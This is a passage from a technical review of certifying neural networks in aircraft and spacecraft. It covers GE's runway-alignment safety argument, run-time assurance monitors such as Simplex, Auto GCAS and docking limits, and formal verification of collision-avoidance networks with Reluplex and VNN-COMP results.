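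The design has cameras on the nose and both wings. Each camera feeds a separate perception unit, made up of an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates, determines a correction and sends commands to the autopilot.

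Paul and colleagues used an existing network and a public dataset from Stanford. The dataset's images came from a flight simulator, in which a Cessna Caravan moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. A camera on the right wing took one picture a second. The network's creators cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted each picture to greyscale and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels. They trained one network on 179,327 images from four lighting conditions and tested it on another 26,396. They also trained a separate network for each condition.

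The study measures performance by mean squared error, with the errors in distance and angle combined into one number. Lower is better:

| Test images | Network trained on all conditions | Network trained on that condition only |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.23 | 2.32 |
| Afternoon | 3.73 | 3.27 |
| Overcast | 2.73 | 1.17 |
| Night | 15.74 | 21.59 |

Training on varied images helped. At night, the network trained only on morning images had an error of 103.40, compared with 15.74 for the network trained on all the images. But the second network's error was still four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. If all of its night error were in distance, a typical error would be about four metres.

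These results are also poor evidence about other runways, because the training and test images show the same runway. They give no evidence about the networks for the nose and left wing, whose cameras would see the runway from different positions.

The team then assessed hazards at three levels. It classified all six failure conditions as catastrophic:

| Level | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
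| Whole system | Loss of steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Whole system | Incorrect steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| Perception units | No data from any of the three | The flight management system may not find the right path |
| Perception units | Dangerously misleading data from the three combined | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
| Neural network | Noise, tilt or distortion missing from the training data | The network gives wrong estimates |
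| Neural network | Inputs unlike the training data, for example after a change of sensor | The filter blocks the image and the network gives no estimate |

The hazard assessment led to one of the example requirements for the network, and to another for the flight management system:

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Perception unit | Calculate the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing |
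| Neural network | Do the same when it receives a filtered image |
| Training data | Include altered images that cover every known, non-malicious variation able to affect the output |
| Flight management system | Announce a failure if the estimates from all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles |

These requirements are illustrations, and the team treated the quality of the training-data requirement as outside the study's scope. A reviewer checking them for Intent would have to return them for revision. None states how large an error is acceptable, whereas an example requirement for the battery monitor gave a tolerance of 1%. They mention the angle but not the distance from the centreline. They also cover the approach, although the training images show an aircraft already on the runway.

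### How level A changed the argument

The three arguments have the same form as they did for the battery monitor. Intent still covers the requirements and the development data, and Correctness covers the training, the final test data and the tests themselves. However, the team had to rethink what counts as a failure for the runway system, because a neural network will sometimes give a wrong answer to an ordinary image, and the battery argument did not clearly account for such errors. The team now treats any network behaviour that could contribute to a higher-level failure as a failure condition, even if developers would consider it normal for the model.

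The perception unit cannot detect such an error on its own because it has nothing to compare its answer with. The team therefore revised the Innocuity argument so that requirements on downstream equipment could mitigate the network's failures. This is why the design has three perception units and a flight management system that compares their outputs.

The result is a hybrid certification in which the Overarching Properties cover only the neural network and its input filter, while the cameras, flight management system and autopilot can follow existing standards. For Innocuity, the applicant needs to show only that suitable requirements for the flight management system exist, and someone else must show that the system meets them.

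The argument also depends on how images are processed before they reach the network. They must be shrunk and adjusted for brightness in the same way in training, testing and flight, or the test results may no longer apply. The team assumes that engineers will verify this step along with the camera equipment. It also assumes that customers, engineers and regulators can agree on the foreseeable operating conditions, and that developers can keep the final test data separate from the development data.

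### Where a tidy argument can fail

The Innocuity argument is logically sound, but one of its premises is that the safety assessment has found every failure condition. The team concedes that this is hard to prove for a real-world system. The team's wider definition of failure helps, because "the network gives a wrong answer" is a single condition covering every wrong answer. The argument then depends mostly on the other premise, that something will mitigate those answers.

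In the runway system, the flight management system has that job, and its example requirement is too weak. If two units agree on a wrong position, no alarm sounds, and similar networks may well make the same mistake. If all three disagree, the system waits ten cycles before sounding the alarm. The study does not specify the length of a cycle, but if it were one second, like the interval between the training images, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres a second would travel 300 metres before the alarm. The alarm also does not steer the aircraft, and in the version with no human supervision there may be nobody to act on it.

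The input filter has a similar weakness. It can prevent a wrong estimate by blocking an unfamiliar image, but if all three filters block the image, the aircraft loses its steering data, which is also catastrophic. A reviewer who checked only that each hazard had a matching requirement could accept the argument even though the aircraft could still leave the runway. The team calls its use of three units a simple, notional example, so these faults do not refute the method.

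Paul and colleagues end by asking how to define an abnormal image, how to test whether a dataset represents complex conditions, how to estimate a network's failure rate and how to detect its failures in flight. These questions bear directly on their premises, so at level A the approach can identify what an applicant would have to prove, but not yet how to prove it.

Reviewers may also disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. The working group behind the properties first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has them, but case studies in 2018 exposed problems with those criteria, so the group published the properties alone. Because the definitions don't specify how much evidence is enough, one reviewer might accept 26,396 test images from a single runway, while another might insist on a hundred runways.

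### The defenders' reply

Daw and Holloway answer that the properties are deliberately abstract so that they can apply to technologies for which no agreed method exists. They consider the battery project's incomplete result a success because constructing the argument exposed a gap in the data. Reviewers can also check a written argument for "defeaters", which are gaps or counterarguments that undermine a claim, and the applicant has to answer them.

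The faults in the runway requirements are easy to find because the team set out how each requirement was supposed to prevent a hazard. This is a strong reply to the charge that arguments merely hide weak evidence. But the faults still have to be fixed, and the method relies on reviewers with the time and expertise to look for them. Daw and Holloway also write that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully. Their examples are case studies, not regulators' approvals of learned systems in aircraft.

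They warn against automating the work too early, since applicants and regulators first need to understand what makes an argument convincing. The GE team has gone further towards automation by writing its hazards and requirements in a structured language, so that a software tool can assemble the assurance case once the evidence exists. Such a tool could find a hazard with no requirement, but it probably could not detect an unsuitable requirement, such as one that relies on an alarm to steer an aircraft.

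### Combining properties with process

The property-based and process-based approaches conflict when one kind of evidence is missing. Suppose a company buys a network whose training records are incomplete. Under EASA's learning assurance, the gaps would be a serious obstacle however well the network performed. Under the Overarching Properties, the company could argue that other evidence makes up for them, although GE's premises about training data would be hard to satisfy. Conversely, a company with excellent records might have no convincing account of what happens when its network is wrong, and it would need one to show Innocuity.

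In most projects, the two approaches can support each other. Daw and Holloway accept that a structured development process can help demonstrate the properties, and the definitions require the applicant to define a process and follow it. Records of data collection and labelling could support the premises about development data. Independent tests could support Correctness, and the safety assessment could support Innocuity. Process evidence would also reveal some faults that tests of the finished model miss, such as consistent labelling errors.

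A shared body of evidence would also save money. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common approach, manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice, which could make some learned systems uneconomic. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing safety agreement between the United States and the EU, which lets each side accept the other's certification findings.

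Approving the runway system would take more than agreement between the regulators. The first edition of ED-324 will only go up to level C, and a level A argument from properties would require a dependable way to catch the network's wrong answers and keep the aircraft under control afterwards.

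## Limiting a learned component with a verified monitor and a backup

Run-time assurance is a way to catch a network's wrong commands and keep the vehicle under control. A trusted monitor sits between an untrusted controller and the vehicle, and overrides the controller when the vehicle is about to leave a safe region. The limiter on NASA's F-15 was an early example.

This approach is attractive because engineers certify the monitor and the backup instead of the network. Both can be short conventional programs with written requirements, traceable code and meaningful coverage tests. If they work, the vehicle stays safe whatever the network commands. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that the monitor does not become harder to verify as the network grows, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change the network. Under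 learning assurance, by contrast, engineers must repeat the model's tests for every new set of weights. NASA commissioned a report on the idea from Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*.

Hobbs and colleagues think some confidence in the network is still necessary even with a monitor. A network that keeps triggering the backup may be safe, but it will do little of the task it was designed for.

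### The Simplex arrangement

The standard design, called Simplex, has four parts:

- a primary controller, which may be a neural network, a complex program or a human pilot
- a backup controller, which calculates a simple safe action
- a monitor, which checks the vehicle's state and the primary controller's command
- a switch, which decides whose command reaches the vehicle

Several times a second, the monitor predicts where the primary controller's command would take the vehicle by the next check. If the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

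The monitor needs a way to determine whether the backup can succeed from the vehicle's current state. Engineers can work out the states from which it can succeed before the flight and store them as a formula, which is quick to check but hard to derive for a complicated vehicle. Alternatively, the onboard computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre at each check and confirm that it ends somewhere safe, such as a parking orbit. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

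With simulation, even the backup controller can be unverified. The computer stores the last backup trajectory that passed the check, and the vehicle follows it if the backup controller fails to find a new one. The safety argument then depends on the check, the prediction and the safe end point.

### The mathematics of a safe region

Engineers describe the safe region with a function *h* of the vehicle's state *x*, which includes its position and speed. The vehicle is in the region when *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The region must exclude states from which an accident is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. So in every state in the region, the vehicle must have at least one available action that keeps it in the region.

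Suppose a spacecraft approaches a space station at speed *v* and is a distance *d* from a point it must not pass. Its thrusters can slow it by at most *b*. Ignoring the small effects of orbital motion, it needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, so a suitable function is:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*

A half-newton thruster decelerates a 50-kilogram spacecraft at 0.01 m/s², so stopping from 0.5 m/s takes 50 seconds and 12.5 metres. Each second of delay in measuring, calculating or firing the thruster adds 0.5 metres, so with a two-second delay the monitor must act at least 13.5 metres away.

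Full braking is always a safe action in this region, because the remaining distance and the stopping distance then shrink at the same rate and *h* stays constant. The simpler choice *h* = *d* would not work, because it is still positive at five metres and 0.5 m/s, where no available action can keep the spacecraft from passing the point.

A Simplex switch would let the network do as it liked until the last moment and then brake fully. A control barrier condition makes the intervention gradual:

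d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. The margin *h* may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all at the boundary. Among the commands that meet this condition, the onboard computer picks the one closest to what the network asked for. With α(*h*) = 0.1*h* per second and no delay, the limits at 0.5 m/s are:

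| Distance | *h* | What the network may command |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 7.5 m | Acceleration of up to 0.005 m/s² |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | Constant speed, but no acceleration |
| 15 m | 2.5 m | Braking of at least 0.005 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 | Full braking only |
| 10 m | −2.5 m | Too late: even with full braking, the spacecraft passes the point at 0.22 m/s |

The proof depends on an accurate model of the spacecraft. If a worn thruster gives 0.008 m/s² instead of 0.01, stopping takes 15.6 metres and the monitor acts too late. Engineers therefore calculate the region for the weakest thrust, longest delay and largest measurement error they consider credible.

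### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The best in-service evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. In this case, the untrusted controller is the pilot. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. If that path would come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

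In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell about 2,700 metres in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it up less than 900 metres above the ground.

NASA worked on the technology with the Air Force for decades. The work began in the mid-1980s as a joint project with what is now NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, according to Space Daily's *NASA Pioneered Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Operational*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one series of joint F-16 tests took 141 flight hours and included about 1,600 automatic recoveries. The team behind the system, including Armstrong, won the 2018 Collier Trophy, a leading American aerospace award.

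The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but confirming that figure would require a count of the collisions it failed to prevent as well as the saves.

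The saves are strong evidence that a monitor can protect a vehicle from an unpredictable controller. But avoiding the ground is a problem that suits a monitor unusually well, because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and a single manoeuvre usually works.

### False alarms

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". A system that interferes with pilots could leave them with no protection, because they can switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

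To find out when an automatic recovery would be a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly toward the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then measured how much later each automatic recovery could have started and still just missed the ground, and set the limit at 1.5 seconds. If a recovery starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, an alert pilot would already have acted, so the recovery does not interfere.

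This leaves little room for error. In the 2016 dive, the F-16 was falling about 400 metres every 1.5 seconds. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at low speed, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Each exception prevents a harmful intervention but leaves the aircraft unprotected while it applies.

Even a very reliable monitor can raise too many false alarms because it makes so many checks. If it checks ten times a second and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it will raise one every 28 hours on average. On an uncrewed spacecraft, each false alarm could waste fuel or cancel a docking. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several bad readings in a row, but this delays the real alarms too. In the docking example, each extra second of delay leaves half a metre less room to respond.

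### Tests with spacecraft

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tested four monitors in simulation. The primary controller was conventional and ignored the safety limits. The main limit capped speed at 0.2 m/s at the target, plus about 0.4 m/s for every 100 metres of distance from it. All four monitors kept the spacecraft within its limits.

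The simplest monitor used a stored formula and a switch. Two other versions simulated a backup trajectory, which steered the spacecraft into an orbit around the target that it could follow indefinitely without using fuel. These took 11 to 13 times as much computing, even though they looked only five seconds ahead. The one that used a switch kept flipping between the two controllers, which can wear out thrusters.

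Learned controllers have gone through similar tests. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to inspect another spacecraft and added a monitor that enforced limits on position and speed. They then tested the system on drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft. The drones faced real disturbances that a simulation may leave out, but they flew in a laboratory, where a failure would matter far less than in orbit.

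Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, flew a neural network on a small satellite after staged tests on the ground. The network chose where the satellite should point. It had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun came close to the target direction, the network correctly gave up the target and turned the sensor away. The framework includes a monitor that enforces such limits, but the team left the monitor's results for a later publication. The flight is therefore evidence that the network worked, but little evidence about whether a monitor would have stopped it if it had failed.

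NASA has also tested independent safety software on small drones meant for flights over cities. Ancel (2024) describes software that runs separately from an unassured autopilot, estimates risk during the flight, and can start an emergency response automatically or through the pilot. Engineers can write monitors with Copilot, an open-source NASA tool. They state the property to be checked in a specialised language, and Copilot generates C code that checks it using a fixed amount of memory. This avoids some programming mistakes, but the engineers still have to choose the right property.

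### Standards and the FAA's view

The main aviation standard for this approach is F3269, ASTM's first standard on run-time assurance for uncrewed aircraft. Its first edition followed the Simplex design, and the second also allowed monitors that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

F3269 allows several backups, each for a different danger, such as the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Two dangers can arise at once, and the backup for one may worsen the other. For example, a climb away from a hill could carry a drone into forbidden airspace. Engineers can build one backup that accounts for every danger, which is expensive, or keep the backups separate and deal with the worst danger first. Separate backups are easier to verify, but the switch then has to handle the difficult choices between them.

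The monitor is safety-critical, so it must be checked thoroughly. Supporters of Simplex therefore favour simple switching rules and pre-planned manoeuvres. Engineers can also verify each part separately. They prove that the part behaves correctly if its inputs meet stated assumptions, then prove that the other parts satisfy those assumptions.

The FAA has not settled on run-time assurance as the way to reduce the risks of AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a study for the agency published in June 2026, covered work from September 2021 to September 2024. It assessed run-time assurance and contingency management among other ways to reduce those risks. Its recommendations include new standards and certification processes for AI. It also recommends more research into real-time monitoring, despite the record of such monitoring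 on fighter aircraft.

### Europe's safety cage

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), numbered ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, contains a European version of the idea for space projects. ESA, national space agencies and industry associations write common standards through ECSS, and the handbook is guidance that supports those standards. ECSS acknowledges that its software-quality requirements do not suit learning systems, and that ESA has no finished standard for qualifying AI, so each project has to set its own.

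The handbook covers supervised and unsupervised learning in every kind of space programme, except for software in criticality category A. Software is in category A if its failure could be catastrophic and nothing else would prevent the catastrophe. If a hardware device, an operating procedure or other software would prevent it, the category drops to B. The handbook can therefore cover a network that could cause a catastrophe only if something else protects against the network's failures. If that protection is software, such as a monitor, it must meet the stricter requirements of category A.

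ECSS calls the protective arrangement a safety cage. The team starts with a failure modes and effects analysis. It then identifies warning states, from which the system can still avoid a catastrophe, and writes rules that take effect when the system reaches one. A rule may block a command, such as one to raise the pressure in a fuel pipe beyond its limit, or trigger an action, such as a collision-avoidance manoeuvre.

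The cage can include conventional calculations, extra sensors, electrical cut-offs and a person with a veto. ECSS advises "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second network adds its own failure modes. For category B, it suggests limiting how much hardware the network and the cage share, so that one power or memory fault is less likely to disable both. It also warns that the vehicle may pass through unsafe states while switching from the network to the backup.

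A tighter cage blocks more dangerous outputs but also prevents the network from doing some useful things. ECSS hopes that better methods, including formal verification, will eventually make the cage unnecessary.

### When the network supplies the measurements

The main objection to run-time assurance is that the monitor needs to know the vehicle's true state. In the docking example, suppose a neural network estimates the distance from camera images as 30 metres when it is actually 10. At 0.5 m/s, the monitor calculates *h* = 17.5 metres and lets the spacecraft continue, as its requirements specify, even though the spacecraft can no longer stop in time.

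The mathematical guarantee covers any bad command from a network, but not a false measurement from one. This is a serious limit because many of the learned systems engineers want to fly, such as runway and crater detectors, supply measurements. AVSI, an aerospace industry research group, ended a project on certifying machine learning by asking when a Simplex monitor cannot work.

The best solution is to give the monitor its own sensor. This can be less precise than the network, because preventing a collision takes less precision than docking. Suppose a simple radar measures distance to within two metres and speed to within 0.05 m/s. To be safe, the monitor assumes the spacecraft is two metres closer than measured and moving at 0.55 m/s. It then has to act at 17.1 metres instead of 12.5, but the extra 4.6 metres is a small drawback compared with the benefit of not relying on the camera. Some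 tasks, however, have no suitable sensor. A radar can measure an aircraft's height above the ground, but it cannot distinguish a runway from a taxiway.

Another approach is to check whether the network's measurements make physical sense. In an ECSS example, a network estimates the distance to another spacecraft during a rendezvous. A Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of the spacecraft's motion with new measurements, calculates the limits within which the next estimate should fall. An estimate outside those limits raises an alarm, and the spacecraft can then ignore the network or move away.

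This catches sudden errors better than gradual ones. If the filter also uses the network's estimates to update its prediction, a slow error can shift the permitted range along with it. Suppose the range allows a difference of one metre and the network's error grows by 0.1 metres a second. Every estimate could fall within the range, yet after 100 seconds the distance would be off by ten metres. Comparing several networks, as in GE's runway design, also fails if they make the same mistake.

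Engineers can also use an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, but it may miss failures in familiar situations. In the satellite test by Hobbs and colleagues, the software used the network's internal activity to predict whether it would meet its pointing requirements, and separately scored how unfamiliar the situation was. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its target-pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The unfamiliarity score stayed low throughout. The simulations had covered the situation well, so an out-of-distribution detector would have given no warning.

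The performance prediction did better, giving nearly six minutes' notice, but this was one event, and the prediction software was fitted to simulated data. Relying on a network's own confidence is even riskier. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) are developing a system that checks AI outputs against fixed rules and validated physics. Their paper, *GURU*, cites evidence that a network's confidence estimates become less reliable when conditions change, which is when monitoring most depends on them.

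A monitor is a much more convincing safeguard for a network that steers using trusted sensors than for one that does the sensing itself. For a sensing network, most of the safety argument depends on whatever independent measurement the project can find.

### When there is no safe place to wait

A rover can stop, an airliner can usually climb away and circle, and most spacecraft can point their solar panels at the Sun and wait for instructions. A lander descending on its engine has no safe state it can hold for long. Each second of hovering above the Moon uses up about 1.6 m/s of the lander's remaining capacity to change speed, so a lander with 50 m/s in reserve could hover for about 31 seconds. Its safe region therefore depends on fuel as well as height and speed, and shrinks as the fuel runs down.

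Once the lander has too little fuel to climb back to orbit, the backup has to finish the landing, whereas Auto GCAS only has to steer the aircraft away from the ground and return control to the pilot.

ECSS discusses a lunar lander in which a network estimates the distance to the surface to determine when to fire the engine. Firing too early wastes fuel, and firing too late causes a crash. A conventional program makes its own, less precise estimate, and a referee compares the two. As the lander descends, the referee gives the conventional estimate more weight.

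This arrangement works only if the conventional program can land the spacecraft alone. The network can then save fuel or improve precision while there is still time to switch to the backup, but the mission does not depend on it. Projects often want a network because conventional software cannot do the task, for example when the only safe landing spots lie among boulders in deep shadow. In that case the monitor may detect that the network has failed but have no adequate backup to switch to.

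## Proving properties of a neural network mathematically

When no backup can take over from a network, the evidence has to be about the network itself. The strongest evidence would be formal verification, a mathematical proof that the network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. Testing cannot show this, because the network could still produce a dangerous output for an input between the tested ones. For a network with five inputs, testing every combination of just 100 values of each would take ten billion tests and still leave such gaps.

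A proof also needs no assumption about which inputs are likely. If the property is false, the search can produce a counterexample, an input that violates the property, and engineers can confirm it by running that input through the network. Engineers already prove properties of conventional code, including the monitors used in run-time assurance, and the model checker that found Remote Agent's deadlock used a similar approach. Proving properties of neural networks is harder, but researchers have been doing it for one set of aircraft networks since 2017.

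### Collision avoidance in 45 small networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises drones when to turn to avoid a collision. To find the best advice for each situation, its designers scored the options beforehand and stored the scores in a lookup table. Even after they reduced it by a factor of about 180, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 512 megabytes of memory in recent GE flight management computers.

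Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, 45 prototype networks could replace it in less than 3 megabytes. Two quantities determine which network to use: the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The chosen network then receives five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
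- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the drone's own speed
- the intruder's speed

It returns five scores, one for each possible advisory: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second. The advisory with the lowest score is selected. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers.

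These networks are unusually well suited to proof because their inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, so an engineer can write a property such as "if the intruder is close and straight ahead, never advise clear of conflict". Developers had tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out faults in a network whose inputs vary continuously.

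### Searching the on-off patterns

The two-unit network from the discussion of code coverage is small enough to verify by hand. Its units are *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1), and its output is *y* = 1000 × (*h*₁ − 2*h*₂). Once it is fixed which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear formula. For inputs from −1 to 3, the patterns are:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output | Highest output |
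|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | 1000*x* | 1000 |
| on | on | 1 to 3 | 1000 × (2 − *x*) | 1000 |
| off | on | none | | |

The output was supposed to be 0 everywhere. To check this with a tolerance of 10, a solver searches each pattern for an input that gives an output above 10 or below −10. In the second row, any *x* above 0.01 does this, so the solver might return *x* = 0.5, where the output is 500. This example shows that the property is false and gives the engineers a specific case to investigate.

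Now suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1200. No row contains a violation, and the rows cover every input in the range, so this proves the property.

The problem is difficult because *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large class of equally hard search problems whose worst cases computer scientists expect to be very slow to solve. It is this hard because a ReLU network can encode logic puzzles. For example, when *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) acts as an "or", giving 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise.

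Solvers avoid checking most of the patterns by calculating bounds. In the example, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 3 and *h*₂ between 0 and 2, so the output cannot exceed 1000 × (3 − 0) = 3000. This bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1200, because it combines the highest *h*₁ with the lowest *h*₂, which never occur at the same input.

Newer tools reduce this problem by bounding each unit with a straight line that depends on the input. Over this range, *h*₁ is never above 0.75 × (*x* + 1), and *h*₂ is never below 0.375 × (*x* − 1). Substituting these into the output formula gives:

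*y* ≤ 1000 × (0.75 × (*x* + 1) − 0.75 × (*x* − 1)) = 1500

The *x* cancels, and the bound falls from 3000 to 1500 without any search. That still isn't enough, so the solver splits the problem on the second unit. If the unit is off, *x* is at most 1 and the output is at most 1000. If it is on, *x* is at least 1, so the first unit must be on too, and the output is again at most 1000. This method, called branch and bound, needs only two cases here instead of four. It saves far more work in a large network, where one split can determine whether many other units are on or off.

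Reluplex, the solver built by Katz and colleagues, used an earlier version of these ideas. It let a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repaired the inconsistencies one by one, and split on a unit only after five repairs had failed to resolve the inconsistency. The researchers found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

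Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on only one. These are the main results:

| Property | Result | Time for the answers |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
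| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | Refuted for 1 network | 11 hours |

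The researchers later judged the second property too strict and its 35 violations acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The last counterexample, however, was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Someone therefore still has to decide whether each property is the right one, which is the usual problem of validating requirements.

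Even a full set of proofs would not show that the system avoids collisions, because each property concerns one piece of advice, and avoiding a collision depends on the whole series of advice given and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested filling this gap by combining their method with earlier work on safe regions.

They also checked whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice. Around one test point, Reluplex found a change that did so within 0.05 on the network's input scale, but proved that none exists within 0.025. Testing a thousand points within 0.025 would have shown only that none of those thousand changed the advice.

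### Faster verifiers and larger networks

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had eleven teams and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

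The ACAS Xu networks are now one of the easier benchmarks. Three tools settled all 186 queries about them within the limit of 116 seconds per query, often in only a few seconds. Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours per network on the first property in the table above. Better hardware explains part of the difference, because the newer tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, uses line-shaped bounds and branch and bound. Its 2026 results on some of the other benchmarks show what is still difficult:

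| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing-life estimators | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

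The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network in the 2026 competition, about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but each VGG-16 query concerned small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. Many units stay on or stay off under all such changes. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they use operations that do not break down into on-off patterns. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

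The verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample; the winner gave one. A false proof is especially dangerous because engineers may stop looking for the fault. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than the winner. That may be real progress, but the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof because its designers had removed most of the queries with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

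Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the machine. An aviation team would have to leave a margin or use a verifier that accounts for rounding on the aircraft's processor.

AI has begun to contribute to this work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in 2026, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It was one of the three tools that settled every ACAS Xu query, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. The AI wrote the program that searches for proofs rather than finding the proofs itself.

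### Trials by EASA, Collins and NASA

The bearing-life networks came from Collins Aerospace, which worked with EASA on a project named ForMuLA, short for "Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance". The networks use a series of sensor measurements to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, so that ground crews can plan its replacement. The properties in the competition were of three kinds:

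- Robustness: the estimate stays nearly the same when between 2 and 16 of the measurements change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when a measurement does, for example falling as a sign of wear increases.
- If-then rules: when the inputs are in given ranges, the estimate is in an expected range.

Collins Aerospace (2023) compares checks near the edge of the operational design domain to the tests with abnormal inputs that DO-178C already requires. Proof would fit naturally into certification as a way to do these checks, since it could cover a whole range of abnormal inputs, while each test covers only one.

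EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can provide evidence for several of the agency's learning assurance objectives, including stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models. A maintenance aid was a cautious choice, because a wrong estimate on the ground is much less urgent than one in flight.

NASA has worked on the requirements as well as the networks. In the talk *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat matched tools from NASA's research on autonomous systems to EASA's 2021 draft guidance. One of them, FRET, translates requirements written in structured English into mathematical logic. It can then check whether any system could satisfy all of them, whatever happens around it. Suppose one requirement calls for a strong right turn whenever an intruder comes close from the left, and another forbids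 strong turns whenever vertical separation is large. No network can obey both when the intruder is close horizontally but far above. Finding this conflict before training would keep the team from trying to fix the network when the fault is in the requirements.

FRET could not yet express probabilities. This was a serious gap because many requirements for learned components allow a stated proportion of errors. Brat listed support for probabilities as future work.

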